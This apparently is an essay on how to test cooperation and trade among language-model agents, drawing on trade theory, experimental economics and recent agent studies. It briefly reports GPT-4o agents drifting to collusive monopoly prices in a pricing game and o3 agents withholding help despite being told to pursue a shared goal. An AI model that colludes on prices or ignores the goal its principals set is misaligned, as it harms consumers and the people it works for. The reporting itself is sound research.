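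Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%.

Many of the models cooperated out of self-interest. If the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability s and otherwise defects, the agent can expect 2s points from cooperating and 1 point from defecting, so cooperating is the better choice once s exceeds 50%. Several models wrote out this calculation. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoffs for mutual cooperation from 2 to 10 and for exploiting a cooperator from 3 to 11, the threshold fell to 10%, and three of the five models in this experiment began to cooperate at much lower scores.

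The calculation makes sense only if the score helps predict how the partner will play. To check whether the models' behavior depended on this, the researchers told five of them where the score supposedly came from. Some sources were relevant, such as a set of questions about decision theory. Two were controls, in which an outside process rolled dice or tossed coins for each agent and compared the results, so a match would not mean the agents were any more alike.

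Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as the random score rose, much as they did with scores from relevant tests. The random scores had little effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, though at a score of 100% DeepSeek V4 Pro cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma 4 about 67%. GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting. The prompt's wording also mattered. When it described the partner as a certain percentage "different" instead of "similar", Gemma 4 cooperated only at 0% different, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether.

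Scores from real comparisons had a similar weakness. Kundu and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers on several benchmarks, then told the models the result before they played a game. The models averaged 1.73 points when the scores came from a benchmark of moral dilemmas, but only 1.02 when they came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The lower average was barely more than they would have earned if they had all defected. The models and the game were the same, so the choice of benchmark accounted for most of the cooperation.

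This is therefore a good objection to tests that tell agents how similar they are, since some models will cooperate because of a meaningless number. It applies less to *CoopEval*, which mixed different models and didn't tell them whether they were facing a copy. Giving the agents different preferences wouldn't solve the problem, because two copies with different preferences may still expect each other to reason alike. Testers can instead mix models, hide the agents' identities, or add a random score as a control.

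### Unknown tastes and many goods

In tests with identical preferences, agents admittedly don't have to learn what the others want. In *CoopEval*, the prompt gives everyone's payoffs. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, agents ask their colleagues for the exact piece they need, and every task earns the same amount.

The agents also have few possible deals to consider. The prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes, only one of which is better for both players than mutual defection. Two agents can divide six red chips and six blue chips in 7 × 7 = 49 ways. If the agents have different tastes and keep them private, neither can tell from its own values which of the 49 divisions would suit both. The number of divisions grows rapidly with more kinds of chips.

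*CoopEval*'s contracts come closest to this sort of bargaining, since the models draft terms that can also change how they share the gain. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. But all payments are in points, which are worth the same to every player, so a model can judge an offer without learning anything about its partner's preferences. *CoopEval* acknowledges that such payments are often impossible outside a game, since someone emotionally attached to an item may lose more by giving it up than the recipient gains. Tests in which agents use contracts to trade goods they value differently are a more direct measure of whether a model can recognise such a case.

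## Where gains from trade come from

The strict argument rests on the premise that agents with identical values have nothing to gain from one another. The exchange of favours in the prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample, but the premise is more plausible for goods, since neither agent gains by swapping identical apples. Whether it holds for goods depends on what "values" means. An agent's tastes are its ranking of all the bundles of goods it might hold. How much it values one more apple depends on both those tastes and how many apples it already has, so two agents with the same tastes can value another apple differently.

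### When a swap can benefit both sides

Economists measure how an agent values two goods relative to each other with the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one good the agent would give up for a little more of the other without ending up better or worse off. The textbook chapter *The Gains from Trade* explains it with food and clothing. If someone gets one more unit of clothing, the rate is the amount of food you could take away to leave them as well off as before. That amount usually shrinks as the person gets more clothing.

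Let x and y be an agent's amounts of two goods, and let its utility be u = √(xy). This agent likes an even mix. Five units of each good give it a utility of 5, while nine of one and one of the other give it only 3. Its marginal rate of substitution, in units of y per unit of x, is

MRS = (∂u/∂x) / (∂u/∂y) = y/x.

Suppose A holds 9 units of x and 1 of y, and B holds 1 of x and 9 of y. To get a little more x, A would give up y at a rate of up to 1/9 of a unit per unit of x, and B at a rate of up to 9. Both gain if A trades B a little x at any rate in between, such as one y for one x. If these two limits were equal, no small trade would benefit both.

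If both agents hold some of each good and their tastes are smooth and convex, a swap can benefit both exactly when their marginal rates of substitution differ at their endowments. Smooth tastes have a single rate at each point, and convex tastes favour mixtures over extremes. Without convexity, a large swap might help both agents even though no small one does.

Economists draw this situation as an Edgeworth box. The box is as wide as the total amount of x and as high as the total amount of y, so every point in it is a way to divide the goods. A's share is measured from the lower left corner and B's from the upper right. The contract curve is the set of points where no swap can help both agents. If both have the utility √(xy), the curve is the diagonal between those two corners, where each agent holds the two goods in the same proportion as the total.

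The chip exchange shows why both agents have to hold some of each good. After the swap, A has all the red chips and B all the blue ones. A red chip is still worth two blue chips to A and only half a blue chip to B, but the agents can't gain from trading again, because A wants more red chips and B has none left.

### The same tastes with different endowments

Now let A and B, who both have the utility √(xy), swap one unit of x for one unit of y at a time:

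| Units swapped | A holds (x, y) | B holds (x, y) | Utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 1 | 1, 9 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 7, 3 | 3, 7 | 4.58 |
| 3 | 6, 4 | 4, 6 | 4.90 |
| 4 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 4, 6 | 6, 4 | 4.90 |

Each agent's utility rises from 3 to 5, although their tastes are identical. The first swap provides half of the gain, so even traders that proposed swaps at random and refused losses might achieve much of it. After four swaps, both agents' rates equal 1 and they should stop.

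If A and B had each started with five units of each good, they could have gained nothing by trading. With these tastes and ten units of each good in total, their utilities can't add up to more than 10, so one could rise above 5 only if the other fell below it. Inequality alone doesn't create gains from trade either. If A has eight units of each good and B has two, A is four times as well off, but both rates are 1, so no swap benefits both.

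With other shared tastes, a difference in wealth can create gains from trade. Suppose both agents have the utility 2√x + y, so each values a marginal unit of x at 1/√x units of y, which falls as they acquire more x. If A has 16 units of each good and B has one, B can buy three units of x for its only unit of y. This raises B's utility from 3 to 4 and A's from 24 to about 24.2. The agents have the same tastes and hold the goods in the same proportion, but A has so much more x that it values the three units less than B does.

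Agents with the same preferences can gain from trade when they start with different goods. In *Taxation Versus Lump Sum Transfers in the Edgeworth Box*, Autor (2016) gives two consumers the same utility function, the quantity of X multiplied by the quantity of Y. The first starts with one unit of X and two of Y, and the second with one unit of X and no Y. The first gives the second half a unit of Y in exchange for half a unit of X. This raises the first consumer's utility from 2 to 2.25 and the second's from 0 to 0.25.

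Agents with the same tastes still have to agree on how to share the gain. From the endowments in the table, they could agree on any outcome in which A ends up with between three and seven units of each good and B gets the rest. At seven, A has traded two units of x for six of y and taken the whole gain, so B is no better off than before. Each agent wants to end up closer to seven, so they have something to bargain over.

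### Different tastes with the same endowments

Agents with identical endowments can still gain from trade if their preferences differ. Suppose A's utility is x^0.8·y^0.2, B's is x^0.2·y^0.8, and each starts with five units of both goods. Each has a utility of 5, but at the margin A would give up 4 units of y for a unit of x, while B would give up only a quarter of a unit. If A trades three units of y for three of x, A holds 8 units of x and 2 of y, B holds 2 of x and 8 of y, and each agent's utility rises to about 6.06. Both would then exchange the goods one for one at the margin, so no further trade could benefit both.

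*The Gains from Trade* retells R. A. Radford's account of the prisoner-of-war camps in Italy and Germany where he was held during the Second World War. The prisoners received fairly equal Red Cross parcels, but they traded actively because they didn't all want the same things. Some badly wanted the cigarettes, while others had no use for them except as money.

Different tastes can also remove gains. Suppose A starts with eight units of x and two of y, and B with two of x and eight of y. If both have the utility √(xy), they can trade until each has five of both goods, which raises each one's utility from 4 to 5. If they have the different tastes from the previous example, they already hold what suits them and have no reason to trade. Markusen and Maskus (2011), in *International Trade*, describe the same effect between countries: differences in demand can exactly offset differences in production,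 leaving relative prices equal and no basis for trade. So different tastes are neither necessary nor sufficient for gains from trade.

### Differences in skill

So far the amounts of the goods have been fixed, but agents that make goods can also gain by changing what they make. Suppose A can produce 8 loaves of bread or 4 pieces of cloth in a day, B can produce 4 loaves or 8 pieces of cloth, and both have the utility √(bread × cloth). Without trade, each does best by spending half the day on each good. A then has 4 loaves and 2 pieces of cloth, B has 2 loaves and 4 pieces of cloth, and each has a utility of about 2.83.

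If they swap only after working this way, they can both end up with three of each good and a utility of 3. But if A bakes all day, B makes cloth all day and they exchange half their output, they both get four of each good and a utility of 4. Most of the gain therefore comes from producing more, and the agents can get that part only if each expects the other to trade afterwards.

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making both goods. In his chapter *On Foreign Trade*, he supposes that England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 men to make a quantity of wine, while Portugal needs 90 men for the cloth and 80 for the wine. If each country makes both goods for itself, England uses 220 men and Portugal 170. If England makes all the cloth, Portugal makes all the wine and they exchange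 one quantity for the other, England needs 200 men and Portugal 160, and each country has as much cloth and wine as before.

Ricardo's example works because England gives up less wine than Portugal does to make the same amount of cloth. It is enough that people in both countries want both goods, and Ricardo doesn't appeal to any difference in their tastes. Markusen and Maskus assume identical tastes when they present Ricardo's model but note that none of its main results depend on that assumption.

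Markusen and Maskus also discuss Japan, whose opening to trade gave economists an unusual chance to measure such gains. Japan was almost closed to trade until 1859 and had almost free trade by 1866. Before it opened, a bar of iron was worth about nine times as much tea in Japan as in London. Better technology abroad had lowered world prices, and Japan's prices for the goods that became its main imports were generally more than double or triple those prices. Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown estimated that free trade was worth about 9% of Japan's GDP a year, not counting any benefit from learning foreign techniques. The figure is rough because they had to assume that Japan's actual trade in the 1860s was close to what it would have been at the old prices.

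Evidence from modern trade also fits Ricardo's account, though loosely. Stephen Golub and Chang-Tai Hsieh compared the United States with nine trading partners, using data from 1970 to 1992. After adjusting for price levels, they found that for seven of the nine, the United States tended to have higher exports relative to imports in industries where its workers were relatively productive. But productivity explained no more than 18% of the variation, and Markusen and Maskus point out that other theories of trade could predict the same pattern.

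### Differences in resources

Ricardo's countries differ in technology. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Swedish economists Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin developed a theory in which countries trade because they have different resources. In the standard version, presented in a textbook chapter from Macmillan, two countries, Home and Foreign, use the same technology to make computers and shoes. Home has more capital per worker, and computers require more capital per worker than shoes do. Without trade, computers are therefore cheaper relative to shoes in Home than in Foreign. Once trade opens, Home exports computers and imports shoes, and both countries gain.

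The model assumes that consumers in the two countries have the same tastes. The chapter calls this "not very realistic", because people in poor countries spend a larger share of their income on shoes and clothing than on electronics. The assumption is meant to isolate the effect of resources. The model shows that countries can gain from trade even when their tastes are the same, but it doesn't show that tastes have no influence on actual trade.

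### Agents that are identical in every way

Even agents with the same tastes, skills and endowments can gain from trade if they produce more by specialising. Suppose each of two agents can make 10 units of either bread or cloth in a full day, but only 3 units in half a day. Each has the utility √(bread × cloth). Alone, each spends half the day on each good and gets 3 units of both, for a utility of 3. If one makes only bread, the other makes only cloth, and they exchange half of what they make, then each gets 5 units of both, for a utility of 5.

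Comparing marginal rates misses this gain if the comparison starts from what the agents make alone. When each agent has three units of each good, both rates are 1, so no swap would benefit both. The agents first have to specialize in different goods. That is risky, because an agent that bakes all day and then finds no partner has ten loaves, no cloth and a utility of 0. The same happens to both agents if they both bake. The gain also depends on the time limit. An agent that could store its goods might bake one day and make cloth the next, averaging five of each per day without a partner.

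Paul Krugman built a theory of international trade on this kind of gain. Earlier economists had noticed it, including Ohlin, who wrote in 1933 that the location of an industry "might simply be due to chance". But such insights lacked a unified theory until the late 1970s, according to *Trade and Geography* (2008), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Krugman's Nobel Prize. Older theories explained trade by differences between countries, but by then most trade took place between similar countries, which often sold each other similar goods, such as different makes of car.

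Krugman's 1979 model has two countries with the same tastes, technology and size. Each consumer likes variety, and each product has a fixed cost, so making more of it lowers the average cost. Krugman (1980), in *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade*, gives a simpler version with the following ingredients:

- A consumer's utility is c_1^θ + c_2^θ + …, where c_i is the amount consumed of product i and θ lies between 0 and 1.
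- Making x units of a product takes α + βx workers, where α is the fixed cost.
- Firms enter until profits are zero, which means that a country with L workers makes n = L(1 − θ)/α products.

Suppose θ = 1/2, α = 5, β = 1 and each country has 100 workers. Without trade, each country makes 10 products and 5 units of each. When the two countries trade freely, each still makes 10 products, but none that the other makes, so consumers can choose from 20. Each worker still consumes half a unit in total but spreads it over twice as many products, and utility rises from about 2.24 to 3.16. Neither country could offer this variety alone, because the fixed costs of 20 products would take all 100 workers and leave nobody to make the goods.

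Krugman writes that this model contains "none of the conventional reasons for trade". It also doesn't determine which country makes which products. Krugman found it unsatisfactory that all the gains came from variety, with no increase in the output of each product. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that tastes in the 1979 version differ slightly from those in this model but are still the same in both countries, and that trade in that version also lowers the cost of each product.

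Identical agents can also gain by sharing risk. Suppose two farmers each have an even chance of harvesting 16 sacks of grain or 4, independently, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the grain they eat. Alone, each farmer can expect a utility of 3. If they agree beforehand to pool their harvests and split them equally, each can expect about 3.08, because each prefers ten sacks to an even chance of 16 or 4. The agreement has to be binding, since a farmer who harvests 16 sacks would later prefer to keep them. If their harvests always succeeded or failed together, pooling would achieve nothing.

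### Different tastes as one cause among five

Markusen and Maskus combine these theories by asking what would have to be true for countries not to trade at all. They list five conditions that are together enough to rule trade out. If only one of them fails, trade becomes possible:

| Condition | Example in which it fails |
|---|---|
| The same production functions | Ricardo's England and Portugal |
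| The same relative endowments | Agents with 9 and 1 units against 1 and 9 |
| Constant returns to scale | A full day yields 10 units, half a day yields 3 |
| The same tastes, with spending shares that don't change with wealth | Prisoners with equal parcels who want different things |
| No taxes, subsidies or other distortions | A subsidy in only one of two countries |

Trade caused by a subsidy isn't necessarily beneficial, so the cause in the last row may not create gains. The other four do, and only one of them concerns tastes. Markusen and Maskus treat the causes as complementary and doubt that any of the conditions holds exactly between two actual countries. They think all the causes probably operate at once, so economists have to measure how much each contributes.

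### Where gains do require different valuations

The premise holds in two simple kinds of exchange, both common in experiments. One is the sale of a single indivisible item for money. If the seller values the item at 7, they won't accept less, and a buyer who also values it at 7 won't pay more. The sale can benefit both only if the buyer values the item more than the seller does. In the double auction that Struski and colleagues ran, giving all 22 traders the same limit price would have reduced the largest possible surplus to zero and made allocative efficiency meaningless.

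Buyers and sellers have to value an item differently to gain from trade, but all the buyers can be identical, and so can all the sellers. If eleven identical buyers each value one item at 10 and eleven identical sellers can each supply one at a cost of 4, the possible surplus is 66. The two sides can value the item differently even if they have the same tastes. A baker who likes bread exactly as much as the customer does can still profit from selling a loaf, because the baker can make another one for less than the customer will pay. A rich buyer may also offer more than a poor seller would accept because money matters less to the buyer.

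The other case is identical linear tastes, in which each unit of a good is always worth the same. If both agents have the utility ax + by and together hold X and Y units of the two goods, their utilities always add up to aX + bY. A swap can't change this sum, so one agent gains only what the other loses. This was true of the chip exchange when every chip was worth one point. The rewards in Fruit Market were linear too.

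Linear tastes also remove the gains from trade that come from individual skill. If bread and cloth are each worth one point, the agent that can make 8 loaves or 4 pieces of cloth bakes and earns 8 points. The other makes cloth and also earns 8, and neither gains by trading. The same applies to the agents that produce 10 units in a full day. An experimenter who awards a fixed number of points per item may therefore eliminate gains that identical agents could have had. If the experimenter instead awards one point for each pair of a loaf and a piece of cloth, an agent with nine loaves and one piece of cloth and an agent with the reverse can each go from 1 point to 5 by trading.

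Even with fixed points, agents can gain from cooperating by exchanging favours, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or by completing a job together that neither could do alone.

### What changes under a shared goal

In all the worked examples so far, each agent cares about its own goods. Suppose A and B instead both want to maximise the sum of their two utilities. If A starts with 9 units of one good and 1 of the other, and B starts with 1 and 9, the sum is 6, and an even division raises it to 10. Either agent would hand over goods to reach that total without asking for payment. Neither would mind which of them benefited, because with these tastes the sum is also 10 if one agent ends up with everything.

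In a market, ownership prevents such an outcome because an agent can refuse a deal that leaves it worse off. *General equilibrium in a pure exchange economy* (Autor, 2025) lists this among the constraints on a market outcome. In Autor's earlier example of two consumers, a government might prefer to give the richer one 1.25 units of each good and the poorer one 0.75. The richer consumer would refuse, since their utility would fall from 2 to 1.56. If both consumers had adopted the government's ranking as their own, they would make the transfer voluntarily.

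A shared goal therefore removes the need to pay for goods or bargain over them. If the score depends only on the total amount of each good, agents don't even have to give each other goods. But they still have to decide what to produce. Suppose the two agents, who can each make 10 units in a full day, share a score of √(total bread × total cloth). If both split their day, they produce six of each good and score 6. If one bakes and the other makes cloth, they score 10, but if both choose bread, they score 0. So even though they agree about which outcome is best, each has to know what the other will do.

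Sharing information can produce gains in the same way. If A knows which of two boxes contains 10 units and B has time to open only one, a message from A raises their expected find from 5 units to 10. The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative* faced a similar problem.

### Which version of the premise holds

A swap of fixed amounts of goods can benefit both sides only if they value the goods differently at the margin. If the premise means only this, it is true, but it doesn't rule out tests with identical tastes, since an experimenter can create different marginal valuations by giving the agents different endowments. To rule out those tests, critics would need the stronger premise that gains require different tastes, which is false. Neither version covers production, where even identical agents can do better by dividing the work.

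Critics are still right about tests where agents can only trade items worth a fixed number of points each. Those agents can gain from trade only if they value the items differently. If agents can only sell single items for money, they need either different valuations or different costs.

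## Whether a language model can be given a preference

An experimenter can create potential gains from trade by adding one line to each agent's prompt. If A's prompt makes a red chip worth two points and a blue chip worth one, and B's prompt reverses those values, the experimenter can calculate the largest possible score. But the agents can reliably find those gains only if they act on the values in their prompts. If they ignore the values and share everything equally, the experiment doesn't test trade between agents with different preferences. Economists who experiment on people met a similar problem decades ago, because people come to the laboratory with their own preferences.

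### Paying people to want something

Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out the usual solution, induced value theory. The experimenter invents a good that has no use outside the experiment and promises to pay the subject R(q) for acquiring q units of it. The good is then worth that payment to the subject, as long as the subject prefers more money to less.

Suppose the experimenter pays $10 for one unit and $16 for two, so R(1) = 10 and R(2) = 16. The first unit is worth $10 to the subject and the second adds $6. If the subject buys q units at price p, their profit is R(q) − pq:

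| Price | Profit from one unit | Profit from two units | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | −$1 | −$6 | Buy nothing |
| $7 | $3 | $2 | Buy one |
| $5 | $5 | $6 | Buy two |

The subject should buy nothing at prices above $10, one unit at prices between $6 and $10, and two units below $6. This is the subject's demand curve, and the experimenter knows it before the experiment starts.

Smith's 1980 paper gives the general case. If U is the subject's utility for money, the subject chooses q to maximise U(R(q) − pq). Setting the derivative to zero gives U′ · (R′(q) − p) = 0. Since more money is always better, U′ is positive, so the best quantity satisfies R′(q) = p. This condition doesn't involve U, so the experimenter doesn't need to know it, and a rich subject and a poor one with the same payment schedule should buy the same amount.

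The method can also assign tastes. If the experimenter pays A $2 for each red chip and $1 for each blue one, A's marginal rate of substitution is 2U′/U′ = 2 blue chips per red chip, whatever A thinks of the colours. Reversing the payments for B gives B a rate of one half. Even if A and B have the same tastes outside the experiment, they have different ones during it, and the experimenter can calculate how much they could gain by trading. Smith had already used assigned values in a market experiment published in 1962.

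Smith denied that this procedure is artificial, pointing out that shares, bonds and banknotes also have value only because of the rights they give their holders. A subject with no right to payment would have no more reason to acquire the good than an investor would have to buy Chrysler shares with no claim to the company's earnings. A language model that receives points from a tester is in much the same position, since it can't exchange them for anything.

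### Four conditions for a payment to work

Smith later expanded the theory in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*, which first appeared in 1982. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of university lecture slides, explains the conditions under which a payment gives the experimenter control over a subject's preferences:

| Condition | Requirement | Problem it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsatiation | The subject always prefers more of the reward | A subject who has earned enough and stops trying |
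| Salience | The reward depends on the subject's actions in a way the subject understands | A flat fee for turning up, which gives no reason to choose one action over another |
| Dominance | The reward outweighs the subject's other costs and values | Boredom or effort deciding the choice |
| Privacy | Subjects know only their own payoffs | Generosity, envy or a wish to come first |

These conditions affect how an experiment is designed. In his own market experiments, Smith paid each subject five cents per trade on top of the profit, because the effort of trading might otherwise have put people off deals with a small profit. Healy adds a fifth condition, parallelism, which concerns whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory.

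Experimenters can't directly observe whether they have met the conditions. *Method in Experiment* (Smith, 2002) lists adequate payoffs among the auxiliary hypotheses behind every experiment. If subjects don't behave as a theory predicts, the theory may be wrong or the payments may have been too small. Similarly, when two models fail to trade in a cooperation test, they may be bad at finding mutual gains, or they may never have adopted the values that would have made the trade worthwhile.

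### What a prompt can do instead

The closest human case to a prompted model is a subject who plays for imaginary money. Smith wrote in 1980 that imaginary money works as well as real money if people enjoy a larger make-believe profit more than a smaller one. But the results are then more likely to depend on who runs the experiment, who takes part and how complicated the task is.

By this standard, a model only has to choose reliably as if more points were better. It doesn't need to want points in any deeper sense, so each of the four conditions is a question about behaviour.

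Telling a model to maximise points doesn't guarantee nonsatiation, which means always preferring more points to fewer. The model may accept the first profitable price because the deal seems reasonable, even when it expects a better one. Paid people do this too, but the experimenter can set the payments so that they earn less when they do.

**Salience.** A tester can repeat the payoff rule in every message, which reminds the model of it more often than most human subjects are reminded. The model still has to apply the rule correctly. A seller that confuses its cost with the buyer's value may make a bad trade even while trying to maximise its points.

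**Dominance** is the hardest condition to meet. A model doesn't get bored, so it needs no five-cent commission, but it may have learned in training to be helpful, fair or agreeable, and these habits compete with the values in the prompt. An experimenter can raise payments to people until they outweigh other motives, but replacing "10 points" with "100 points" in a prompt doesn't give a model anything more to gain.

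**Privacy** is easy to arrange because every agent has its own prompt, though agents may still reveal their values while bargaining. Many tests, including *CoopEval*, remove this privacy by showing players one another's payoffs. Some disclosure is unavoidable in a social dilemma, since players who see only their own payoffs may not realise that they are in one. The tester then can't rule out generosity by hiding information and has to measure it.

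### When fairness overrides the assigned value

A trained disposition can act as a home-grown preference. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), an early argument for experimenting on models in place of people, gives two reasons to expect this. Developers design models to respond to prompts much as a person would, and the training text contains common social preferences. Both help researchers simulate people, but make it harder for a tester to get a model to adopt unusual values.

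The chip exchange shows how this can produce apparent cooperation. A starts with the six blue chips and B with the six red ones, so each has 6 points. If both ignore their assigned values and agree to split each colour evenly because that seems fair, each ends up with three red and three blue chips, worth 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 9 points. A full swap would have given each 12, so the agents have collected half of the possible gain without using their assigned values.

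Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) found that unmodified language models cooperate too much in standard economic games and respond weakly to payoffs. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a policy paper by three members of the team (Chen, Hansen and Lu), describes the main experiment. GPT-4o, an older model, played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games (in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing). Each game had six sets of payoffs, and there were fifty sessions in all. The researchers then estimated which utility function best fitted the model's choices and compared it with estimates for people.

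The main part of such a function looks like this:

u_A = x_A − α · max(x_B − x_A, 0) − β · max(x_A − x_B, 0)

Here α measures envy, the dislike of having less than the other player, and β measures guilt, the dislike of having more. GPT-4o's α was 0.18, close to the 0.16 for people, but its β was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people.

This difference is large enough to change the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If A defects against a cooperating partner, A gets 5 points and its partner gets 0. With β = 0.67, that result is worth 5 − 0.67 × 5 = 1.65 to A, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. With β = 0.24, it is worth 3.8, so A is still tempted to defect. An agent with GPT-4o's estimated guilt of 0.67 therefore faces something closer to a stag hunt, in which it prefers to cooperate if its partner does. An experimenter who scored it on its assigned points would wrongly conclude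 that it had resisted a temptation to defect.

The formula may make GPT-4o's choices look more orderly than they were. Chen and colleagues report that these choices hardly changed with the payoffs and had little connection with its predictions of the other player's choices. They call such models "nice but naïve". They also acknowledge that researchers can summarise almost any set of choices with a few parameters, so a utility function is informative only if it also predicts behaviour in new situations.

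Even if a language model chooses consistently, it may be following preferences that the tester didn't assign. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which language models behaved much like textbook economic agents when choosing between goods, risks and dates of payment. But it also compares training to an incomplete contract, which can't specify everything a designer wants, and concludes that we can't be sure what the resulting agents are optimising.

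### Instructions and training

Telling GPT-4o to be purely self-interested changed its average behaviour only modestly, and it still didn't respond much to the payoffs. Training it on a few hundred synthetic examples worked better. Each example paired a set of payoffs with the action a purely self-interested agent would take and the reasoning behind it. This training moved the model's estimated utility function substantially towards self-interest and made its actions fit its expectations better. A second version, trained to give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way, also moved towards its target.

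The training also changed behavior in a different kind of task, a pricing game in which two agents repeatedly set prices after being told not to undermine profits. Ordinary GPT-4o drifted up to the monopoly price and sometimes above it, where the sellers' combined profit is lower. The self-interested version settled at the monopoly price, while the second version was less prone to stable collusion. Training on a few hundred examples can therefore give a model something that works like a preference, at least in these games. But a benchmark that retrains the models it tests no longer measures the ones people use.

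Newer models seem to adopt simple selfish goals more readily, since they often defect in *CoopEval*. The o3 agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative* had the opposite problem from GPT-4o and withheld help even when instructed to pursue a shared goal. So prompts can work, but a prompt that works for one model and goal may not work for others.

### Do agents need something at stake?

A more radical objection is that no prompt can give a model a real interest in the outcome. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that models learn to predict text and that a predictor bears none of the consequences of the events it predicts. People in an experiment have spent their lives competing for resources and protecting their reputations, so even a small payment appeals to interests they already have. Downes and colleagues write that, for a model, "a number in a prompt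 is not a stake" unless it lasts and limits what the agent can do later.

They tested whether lasting consequences change behaviour with 540 agents, divided equally among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew materials from a common stock for eight rounds, with each agent requesting between 0 and 36 units per round. There were three conditions:

- **Stated payoffs:** agents received the materials they requested, but nothing carried over to the next round.
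- **Lasting stakes:** each agent had a reserve of 50 units. Its requests added to the reserve, and every round cost it 20 units. If the reserve ran out, the agent was out of the game for good.
- **Story only:** the prompt described the situation but not what happened to the materials.

With lasting stakes, an agent needed 160 units to survive eight rounds, and its reserve covered 50. It had to request the other 110 units, an average of 110/8 = 13.75 per round. Afterwards, the surviving agents stated how much they would request for each of ten possible averages of the other agents' requests.

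Lasting stakes changed the answers of two of the three models. When others took little, Llama agents with stated payoffs planned to take 30 units or more, about as much as the group could sustain. Those with lasting stakes planned to take about 18, a little more than they needed to survive. Nova's answers fell by 8.8 units in the same situation, while Claude's didn't clearly change.

Claude's behaviour during the game did change when the stakes were lasting. In the final round, when restraint no longer had a purpose, Claude agents with stated payoffs requested 17.7 units more than in the middle of the game. With lasting stakes, they requested only 6 units more. For Llama, the increase fell from 9.2 units to 0.6.

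The models responded to the change, but these results don't show why. The version with lasting stakes also gave the agents a running balance and a clear number to aim for, so they may just have solved an easier arithmetic problem. Downes and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a control in which agents see the same balance but stay in the game when it runs out. For someone who only wants agents to act on assigned values, the finding is useful under either explanation, since a visible running balance is easy to add to a test.

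Many agents failed to look after themselves even when their survival depended on it. By the end, 22% of the Claude agents with lasting stakes had run out of reserves, along with 25% of the Llama agents and 32% of the Nova agents. The Claude agents that ran out had requested 13.4 units per round on average, just short of the 13.75 they needed. Nova agents tended to raise their requests too late.

Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents followed a familiar story about saving a common resource instead of responding to the payoffs they faced. Taking more would have harmed nobody, because the software granted every request in full and never let the stock collapse. But the agents couldn't know that a collapse was impossible, and they had been warned that it would remove everyone, so their restraint was understandable. It is harder to explain why they would let themselves fall short by a third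 of a unit per round, unless they had miscalculated. Miscalculating would be a failure of salience, whereas following the story would be a failure of dominance.

No agent's answers followed the pattern of a free rider, who takes the maximum whatever others do. In a well-known experiment with people, about 30% were free riders. The comparison is weak because the people played a different game, and because the agents couldn't affect one another and so had nothing to free-ride on. Downes and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their experiment as a test of sensitivity to consequences, not of cooperation.

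### Would different personas produce different preferences?

The agents may also have answered alike because all those in a condition received the same prompt. A model given one prompt may keep giving its most typical answer even if it could play a selfish character when asked. Prompts with varied backstories, occupations and stated preferences might have produced some free riders, even if the agents had no lasting stakes.

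Downes and colleagues consider this the most plausible alternative to their own explanation, but they didn't test it. They reply that the agents could have converged on any strategy, yet converged on cooperation. This reply isn't very strong, because restraint may well be the most typical response to a story about a shared resource, in which case a model that always gives the typical response would cooperate. They propose a more informative experiment, which would give agents different personas, keep the payoffs free of lasting consequences, and check whether a selfish minority appears.

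It is also uncertain whether training for helpfulness causes the excess cooperation. Downes and colleagues cite a study by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, which found that the open model Llama-3-8B tended to cooperate even before its developer trained it to follow instructions, and that the tendency was weaker after that training. The study covers one pair of models and one game. If the result holds more widely, testers can't avoid excess cooperation by using models without such training.

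Even if Downes and colleagues are right that models have no interests of their own, a test of trade may not require such interests. Induced value theory concerns choices, and a market's surplus depends only on whether agents buy and sell in line with their assigned values. Downes and colleagues accept that a model with fixed weights can in principle pursue an objective. The practical difficulty is getting the model to pursue its assigned objective when a more familiar response is available.

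### Agents with preferences on loan

An agent that acts for a person doesn't need preferences of its own, but it has to learn what the person wants and bargain accordingly. Anthropic has tried this twice with its employees.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents then traded on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

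Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, of which only one counted. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Across the items that sold at least twice, agents running on Opus earned $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller each time, went for $65 when the seller's agent ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku.

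Bargaining instructions had little effect. Some employees asked their agents to be friendly, while others wanted them to "negotiate hard". Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from asking prices that were about $26 higher on average. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on what sellers earned. Aggressive instructions also didn't significantly increase the chance of a sale or reduce what buyers paid.

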